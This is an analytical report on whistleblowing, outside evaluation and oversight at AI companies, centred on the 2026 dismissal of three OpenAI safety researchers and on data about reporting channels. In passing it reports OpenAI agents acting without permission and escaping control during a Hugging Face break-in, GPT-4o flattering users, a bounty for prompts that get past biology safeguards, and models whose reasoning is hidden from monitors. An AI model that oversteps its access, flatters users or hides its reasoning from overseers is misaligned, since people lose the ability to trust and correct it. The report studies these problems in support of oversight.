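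Accounting has a better arrangement. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee chooses and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. An AI company's safety committee could appoint its evaluators the same way and receive their reports before executives can redact them. This might also help with the concern in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions.

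### Shareholders

Shareholders know little about a company's tests, but they have an unusually reliable way to get the directors' attention. Under the federal rule in force in 2025, a shareholder who had held $25,000 of a listed company's shares for a year could put a proposal of up to 500 words to a vote at the annual meeting. Smaller holdings qualified after two or three years. Boards normally recommend how shareholders should vote on each proposal and explain why, so the directors have to take a position on it.

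Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, filed a shareholder proposal at Microsoft in 2023 asking for a report on the risks of misinformation produced with generative AI. Microsoft's board opposed it, pointing to the AI reporting the company already did or had planned. About 21% of the votes went in favour, which is high for a proposal the board opposes but far from a majority. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI the following May, but it had promised that report before the vote, so Arjuna deserves little of the credit.

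Most such proposals don't bind the company even if they pass. At Anthropic, whose founders hold just over half the votes on general matters, a proposal could pass only if some of the founders supported it. The process is also too slow for the in-house evaluator, who has ten days, because a company must receive proposals months before its yearly meeting.

Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain company records, such as board minutes, if they have a credible reason to suspect mismanagement. The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors over the listeria outbreak had first used this right to get records, which helped him argue that the board had never discussed the contamination. A shareholder in an AI company could similarly try to find out whether its directors had ever heard about rushed tests. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, mostly to formal documents, so a shareholder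 probably could not get the transcripts of a biology test.

### Independent researchers

A researcher with an ordinary account can test a model after launch, and sometimes doesn't need an account. In August 2026, Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, searched the open web for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found two months of activity by OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki. According to TNW, nobody had tipped them off, and they weren't auditing OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had known for weeks but had said nothing publicly. Altman responded to criticism of the delay in disclosing such incidents by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

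The two researchers had signed no agreement and did not depend on OpenAI, so they could take their findings to Reuters. A researcher who tests a model through an account is more exposed, because the company can suspend the account for breaking the terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

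Developers also pay people who find certain faults. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past its biology safeguards on all ten of its test questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Programmes like this tell engineers about a fault quickly, which may be enough in most cases. They don't help a researcher who thinks the engineers aren't taking her findings seriously enough, and neither a bounty nor a letter to the press guarantees that a director will hear about the problem.

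An outsider could show that the in-house evaluator's score was too low, though the model would already be on sale by then. They would need a prompt that stopped the model from refusing, a set of similar questions, and a biologist to mark the answers.

### Users

Users see only what a model writes to them, but they number in the hundreds of millions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

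OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and the other tests and a trial with users looked good, so the company went ahead. Public complaints succeeded within days, although the testers' doubts hadn't stopped the launch. But flattery is easy for anyone to recognise, and a company can undo it. Users are badly placed to notice that a model can help with a pathogen, and those who find out may not report it.

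Thumbs-down buttons and support forms send complaints to staff, and there is no known documented case of a user's complaint reaching a developer's board this way. Some complaints can go to the authorities instead. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. This route is for incidents, so it wouldn't suit someone who merely thinks a test was poor. In Europe, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national market surveillance authority.

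### Groups that check companies' promises

Campaign groups compare what companies publish with what they do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in the cyberattack category. The group argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that these were missing.

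OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. Whether or not OpenAI had complied, the group raised a serious question by comparing two public documents. This method can't reveal a faulty scoring script, and it works less well when a framework is vague.

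Groups without legal standing can try to influence people who have it. Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's nonprofit had kept a critical responsibility for safety when the company restructured, and that the July breach was the biggest test of that arrangement so far. No public reply from OpenAI's directors is known, and they had no duty to give one. A letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware may have more effect, because they negotiated the conditions those directors now work under.

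### Whether evaluators can replace whistleblowers

If METR can read the transcripts, the in-house evaluator might not need to risk her job to raise a concern. METR can publish under its own name and has no shares waiting to vest. It also doesn't seem short of money, since it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR depends on developers for access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to rely on it financially or operationally. But METR can't examine Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's permission, so some operational dependence is unavoidable. A company can also end the relationship without doing anything as visible as firing someone. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, and then seems to have had no special access for about a year, according to *AI companies aren't really using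 external evaluators*, a 2024 post on LessWrong.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) argues that a company under a voluntary regime "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". All three writers support whistleblowers, so their doubts about a substitute for whistleblowing are to be expected. Still, the German wiki incident supports their argument well, since it took two people with no access to make it public.

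Evaluators have an advantage over employees because they can see inside several companies. Suppose three developers run similar biology tests, and two of them give the model ten attempts per question while the third gives it one. An employee of the third might think one attempt was normal, but an evaluator who had worked at all three would know it was unusual.

She might not be able to say so publicly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That may be justified if it gets rival companies to take part, but it makes the comparison much less useful to the public. METR could still tell the third company privately that its test was unusually weak.

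Evaluators can also withhold reassurance by declining to assess a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that on 5 February 2026 Apollo reported findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway. Readers can learn from such a refusal that evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown.

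The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. Developers and their critics mostly agree on this, and an example shows why. Suppose METR checks a quarter of a company's tests, chosen at random, and reads five transcripts from each. In the biology test, the model refused to answer ten of the 100 questions. If METR picks that test, it has about a 42% chance of reading at least one refusal. Because it has only a one-in-four chance of picking the test, its overall chance is about 10%. It would then have to notice how the script had scored the refusal. The in-house evaluator could tell METR which test to open, if she were allowed to talk to it.

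## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the same time: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak's job that summer included talking to METR, and he says the company dismissed him over how he did it. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny passing on anything confidential and believe the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI has published no evidence, so most public information about the allegations comes from the researchers themselves.

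### What they wanted OpenAI to do

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability, which researchers call monitorability. Wang was a co-author, along with leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company could lose monitorability by building a model that reasons more through internal computations nobody can read.

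Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, reconstructs the months before the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to pursue such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

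By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Few employees can raise a concern with a director so easily, but Balesni was asking for a new policy that only the company's leaders could agree to, which is easier to raise with a director than a complaint about a colleague's work.

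Korbak's disagreement was about METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

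As METR's contractor, Greenblatt had good reason to discuss the agents' logs with Korbak. He was also campaigning on the design of future models, one of OpenAI's most closely guarded subjects. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt could therefore have included some that were part of his job and some that broke a rule.

Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Her main public concern was that AI development was moving too fast, and she and 393 other OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on pacing it.

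### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Eight days later US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted outside auditing of its agents' behaviour and had made Astra harder to audit. Both of the researchers' concerns were now public controversies, and OpenAI had a leak to investigate.

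Within weeks, OpenAI's security investigators called in the three researchers and some of their colleagues, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. On the phones, the investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

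Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for an employee's personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A leak inquiry could meet that condition, so the request may well have been lawful.

A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at two o'clock and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The news broke on 1 October. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House Accord two days earlier, committing the company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

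### The accounts side by side

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's leadership responding to what they had heard about the reasons for their dismissal. OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The reply applied to all three and gave no details about any of them. A spokeswoman's comments to the *Journal* were a little more specific.

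| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason OpenAI gave in person, according to the researcher | He dealt with METR through unsanctioned channels | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | She repeatedly opened an executive's email |
| The researcher's answer | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out the rules for the investigation | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
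| OpenAI's public comment | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals | The same | Her access was not itself the problem |
| Evidence that would help | Instructions about how to communicate with METR | The authorisation to talk to Greenblatt, and the document he received | The mail system's logs |

Both sides agree that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang could still open an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the executive originally gave her access for recruiting, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking which were which.

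The three researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether anything confidential left the company, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI dismissed them. All three deny being The Information's source and argue that its article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI hasn't publicly accused them of that leak. It has said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and Mowshowitz describes its reply to the letter as alleging an additional breach of trust that the three hadn't mentioned.

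Nobody outside OpenAI knows what that additional alleged breach was. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. The three believe the rumour is based on a mistake and say OpenAI never raised it with them. It may be unrelated to the alleged breach. The public statements also don't make clear why Wang was dismissed. If her access wasn't the problem, OpenAI presumably objects to what she did with it, but she says she never shared the email's contents.

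An employer has fair reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including the employee's privacy and the risk of a defamation claim, but these don't explain why the researchers themselves received nothing in writing. A cautious lawyer might have advised against a written explanation because it could become evidence in court. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026, carried by KJZZ).

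### How OpenAI's own policy applies

Both sides can cite OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy in their favor. The company prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, and Balesni's Slack post and proposal and Korbak's objections about METR's access seem to fit that description. If OpenAI dismissed them for these actions, it broke its own ban on retaliation.

The policy also lets staff take concerns to outside authorities, such as regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, without telling the company first. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so talking to them doesn't count as reporting to an authority. OpenAI's list of Misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper system access and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI could therefore classify its allegations against all three researchers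 under types of Misconduct already on the list.

The rule against unapproved channels appears in the policy next to an obligation to keep records subject to a legal hold, an instruction to preserve possible evidence. This suggests a legitimate reason for objecting to Signal. In September, California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and later sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If an employee had discussed the break-in in messages that deleted themselves, OpenAI might have been unable to hand them over. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right, but deleting messages to protect them from theft also makes them unavailable to investigators.

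Whether a disclosure was unauthorised depends on what managers had allowed. The letter says that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. OpenAI says the policies were clear. Both could be right, since an employee may know that he must protect trade secrets but not know whether he may use Signal to explain a log file to METR's contractor.

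Global Security Investigations, the team that asked to see the researchers' phones, is also one of the channels OpenAI offers staff for reporting Misconduct. Employees who want to complain about a manager but have private messages on their phones will probably use a different channel.

### Whether the law protects talking to METR

The three would probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their work included assessing the risk of a developer losing control of a model. But the Act doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, so it would not have protected Korbak if he had told METR about a catastrophic danger. It could have protected him if he had given the same information to the attorney general, whose staff would have found the logs much harder to interpret than METR would.

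Section 1102.5 covers reports to another employee who can investigate a violation and to public bodies conducting an investigation. A lawyer could point out that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, but METR's staff weren't OpenAI employees, and METR is not a public body.

The researchers would have a stronger case based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive, and Korbak says he raised his concerns about METR internally, so at least some of the people they told probably qualify as recipients under SB 53. It is less clear whether the law covers what they reported. A report must concern a violation of the law's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a model evading its developer's control as a source of such risk, and OpenAI's agents had just done so. But a warning that some future design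 might hide a model's reasoning falls well short of identifying a specific danger.

Korbak also complained about METR's access, but restricting it broke no rule under SB 53 unless OpenAI's published framework promised outside investigators a certain level of access. The researchers would have a better claim if one of them had told a manager that OpenAI's testing or monitoring of Astra violated its framework. Their letter describes many safety concerns but doesn't claim that they reported a breach of law.

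### What a court would need to know

If any of the three researchers made a protected report, that researcher could win a suit under section 1102.5 without proving that the stated reason for the dismissal was a pretext. Evidence of pretext would still help a great deal.

The court would want to know how OpenAI treated other employees. The investigators also questioned staff who, as far as anyone knows, kept their jobs. If one of them had used Signal to talk to outsiders but had never criticised the company's safety work, OpenAI would find it hard to explain why it dismissed only the critics. Its explanation would be much stronger if it had previously dismissed people for using Signal in similar circumstances.

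A judge would also look at documents from before the inquiry began. An email in which a manager complained about Balesni's proposal or Korbak's support for METR would suggest a motive. An explanation that changed over time might too. Korbak says he was told only about his communication with METR, while OpenAI later told the press that Signal wasn't the sole reason and that the misconduct went further. But an employer can give a short explanation in a tense meeting and a fuller one later without having invented either.

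The deleted messages could hurt either side. OpenAI has to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway, and it can't easily prove a leak without the messages. But if the researchers had a duty to keep them, a court might infer that the messages would have hurt the researchers' case.

OpenAI has two good points about its motive. First, the researchers had criticised the company openly for some time without losing their jobs. While working there, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Second, the leak explains the timing, because it gave OpenAI a reason to investigate people who worked on monitorability and talked to Greenblatt.

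The researchers' strongest argument is probably that OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates at the same hour for apparently different offences. An accidental click on an executive's email has no obvious connection to a Signal chat about logs. A single investigation can uncover unrelated misconduct, but OpenAI would have to show that it would have treated a recruiter who made Wang's mistake just as seriously.

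None of the three researchers appears to have sued. A former xAI engineer has sued that company in a California court, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks from its chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). A judgment in that case may show how California courts treat safety warnings at AI companies.

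### What the letter asked for

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They didn't ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals. They made three main requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping them.
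- It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and hold back from developments that would reduce it further.
- It should keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts.

They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This last request may be the most useful, because it would help no matter which account of the dismissals is true. With clear rules, employees would know whom they can talk to, which subjects they must avoid, which apps they can use and which manager can approve an exception. If the evaluator with the faulty biology test worked at OpenAI, she could check the rules before risking her job by telling METR about the refusals.

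Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that clear rules about what staff can share won't settle every argument. It excludes model architectures, which were Balesni's concern, because of the risk of leaks. Under Anthropic's rules he would have known the limit, but he still couldn't have discussed a particular model's design with METR.

OpenAI accepted the requests quickly. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Mowshowitz says OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and suggests judging the company by the rules it writes for contact with outsiders.

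### Evidence that staff are afraid

According to the letter, the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Korbak later told the *Journal* that people still at OpenAI said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang warned current employees that they "could be next, without being told why", in a post quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

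This is weak evidence, since it comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. But employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so under their own names. Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case. They may have been frightened, lawyers may have told them to keep quiet, or they may not have known what happened. Figures showing whether staff raised fewer concerns through OpenAI's channels after October, or turned down more requests to talk to evaluators, would be more informative, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

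The dismissals could discourage people even if every allegation is true. An employee who knew that the three had passed on a secret design could avoid doing the same, but one who knows only that they mishandled something sensitive is safest avoiding outside researchers altogether. Staff may also remember earlier cases, such as the April 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, reported in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

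### What happened next

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. No answer from OpenAI has become public. Individual members of Congress can't make a company answer their questions without a committee subpoena.

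The lawmakers' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees reached people who could have fixed the problem but did not persuade them. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

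California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, could reveal such warnings. The suit concerns the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, and press accounts of it don't mention the dismissals. But the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)), and a record of employees warning executives would be good evidence of what the company knew. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent about the incidents (The Vanguard USA).

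On the same day, OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened, although the evaluators get less access than Altman had promised. Apollo's list of approved staff removes some of the guesswork criticized in the letter, but it also makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern privately.

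Later in November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to common limits on their models' capability until they can understand and monitor them better. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*). The proposal has the same aim as Balesni's, but it would limit capability, whereas Balesni wanted to rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning. Pachocki's proposal also depends on rivals agreeing to it. Koch and his co-authors are sceptical of Pachocki's assurances because OpenAI released Astra two days after he said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor, and its documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor.

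OpenAI has not published new general rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Its Safety and Security Committee has not publicly answered the letter or said whether it examined the dismissals. The committee can demand information from executives, so it could ask for the investigators' file and check whether the evidence supports the reasons OpenAI gave.

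## Evidence on whether reporting channels work

Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in a biology test. A reporting channel works if she knows about it and trusts it enough to use it, if someone reruns the test because of her report, and if she keeps her job afterwards. A channel may meet only some of these conditions. For example, staff may trust a hotline that never changes a decision, or a company may correct a test and then push out the person who found the flaw. AI companies publish almost nothing on any of this, so most of the numbers come from campaigners' surveys and from other industries.

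### What staff know about their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and reports that a large share of them didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. In its anonymous survey, one respondent wrote that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using an official channel, rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

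A podcast episode with AIWI's founder, Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, gives two rough figures from this research. Most insiders didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half of the survey's respondents doubted their own ability to tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. A better hotline would do little for those people, because their difficulty comes before the decision to report. They need someone who can tell them whether one attempt per question is normal. (AIWI runs a service that does this, so it has some interest in the finding.)

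AIWI's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, how it recruited them or the full list of questions, so "most" is hard to interpret. If 8 of 12 people gave the same answer and they were a random sample of staff, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 90%. With 80 of 120, the range would be about 58% to 75%. AIWI's respondents probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions may be unusually worried about their employer. The answers also predate SB 53's duty to notify covered employees of their rights, so awareness may have improved since.

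AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. According to AIWI, any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover which concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses recruitment routes that give it some idea of who is responding, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes self-contradictory responses.

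AIWI has promised a report on its survey, but no results appear to be public yet. The respondents will be volunteers, and the most frightened employees may not take part. AIWI also says it won't compare companies. That should make people more willing to answer honestly, but it means the survey can't show whether Anthropic's channel works better than xAI's. Employers could run a more representative survey themselves, and at least one has objected to outsiders surveying its staff. It sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal channels, according to Transformer.

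*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey by a private firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. The 82% figure deserves little weight here. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would count someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. Silence in a meeting is also different from failing to use a confidential channel, which exists partly for people who don't want to speak in meetings. The answers about equity do fit the incentives that unvested shares create.

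Larger surveys of other industries also find pressure not to report. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Among those who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54% said they had felt pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). This figure leaves out everyone who gave in to the pressure, so it can't show how many reports companies lost.

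### How fear reduces the chance of hearing about a flaw

Trust in a reporting channel can greatly affect whether a company hears about a flaw, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose five people notice that a scoring script counts refusals as wrong answers, and each independently reports it with probability 0.2. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the company has about a 67% chance of hearing about the flaw. If fear lowers each person's probability of reporting to 0.05, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

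The first figure is fairly reassuring only if colleagues decide independently whether to speak up. In that case, the company usually finds out even though four out of five people say nothing. But colleagues have the same manager, hear the same rumours and remember the same dismissal, so their decisions aren't independent.

Suppose instead that the team's willingness to report varies. Half the time, people feel safe and each reports with probability 0.4. The other half, they have just seen a colleague escorted out of the building and nobody reports. The average person still reports 20% of the time, so a survey would give the same figure as before, but the chance of at least one report is now half of 1 − 0.6^5, or about 46%.

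Hiring more people doesn't fix this. The company would hear about the flaw almost 99% of the time from twenty independent observers, but only about half the time from twenty who share the same fear, because they all stay silent together. A company that relies on many people observing a test has less protection than it may think, and one badly handled dismissal can silence a whole department. This is why the October 2026 reports of fear among OpenAI staff are worrying, though the evidence for them is weak.

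People who aren't afraid to complain may also stay silent if each assumes that someone else already has. Often, only one person notices a flaw. If the evaluator is the only person who thinks the refusals matter, and she has a 20% chance of reporting them, the company has only a 20% chance of hearing about them.

### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the most systematic comparison of companies' whistleblowing arrangements. Its latest edition (July 2026) covers nine developers and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Three of its 37 indicators concern whistleblowing.

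A company can publish nothing about its whistleblowing policy, fragments of it, or the full policy. The next levels of transparency are publishing every document the policy refers to, and then adding figures on reports and outcomes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, and neither had published outcomes.

The institute's staff scored the quality of each company's policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, grouped into five categories. They took most of the points from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and added some specific to AI, such as protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. A company got zero on any point where the institute found no information. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. The table also gives the overall scores from the previous edition, published by the Future of Life Institute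 in December 2025.

| | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Checks on the system | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
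| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine companies score highest for telling people where to report and lowest for checking whether the system works. Meta's score of 2 in the latter category comes entirely from training its staff. All nine scored zero for measuring effectiveness, for independent certification and for watching over reporters for a year after an investigation.

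The scores are less useful for predicting what would happen to the evaluator. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, the two points that matter most to someone facing a launch in ten days. But those deadlines cover only Misconduct, so they probably wouldn't apply to her report.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind almost as high as Anthropic, even though DeepMind hadn't published a whistleblowing policy, because the institute relied on DeepMind's answers to a questionnaire. Many of the questions are tick-box questions. One in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asks whether the policy protects people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause to believe, and all four companies that answered said yes. California treats these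 two standards differently, so an employee there needs to know which one applies, but the answers don't show which one a policy uses.

A company's score can change just because the institute has different information about it. Meta's score more than doubled in seven months, but Meta had answered only the later questionnaire, and it told the institute that it was still developing its protocols for reporting AI risks. Anthropic's mark for protecting responsible disclosure to the media fell from 10 to 0, although there is no sign that it had withdrawn any protection. The mark probably fell because the institute used Anthropic's survey answers for the earlier edition and its newly published policy for the later one.

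The institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also campaigns for stricter control of AI. AIWI supported its research on whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations' criticisms are not fully independent. But the marks for each point are public, so anyone can find the problem with OpenAI's deadlines.

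A third indicator covers how companies have actually treated people who speak up. A panel of outside experts then grades each company's overall governance, including its legal structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies failed. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had a reasonable written policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

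### What other industries show about results

The best evidence that internal reports do some good concerns ordinary corporate misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from 2004 to 2017 at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The reports came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic has used for anonymous reports. Stubben and Welch looked at how much information each report contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended. They then compared companies whose staff used the system a lot with those whose staff used it little.

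Companies with more internal reports had fewer legal problems later. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The association was stronger over three years. The differences are modest, equivalent to about 48 lawsuits instead of 50, for a large increase in use. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

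The study can't show that the reports caused the improvement, because neither hotlines nor employees' fear of speaking up was randomly assigned to companies. A company with decent managers may get more reports because people trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it behaves better, even if nobody reads the reports. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance and weak internal controls used their systems less, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. NAVEX sells reporting systems and has promoted the findings, though this commercial interest doesn't make them wrong.

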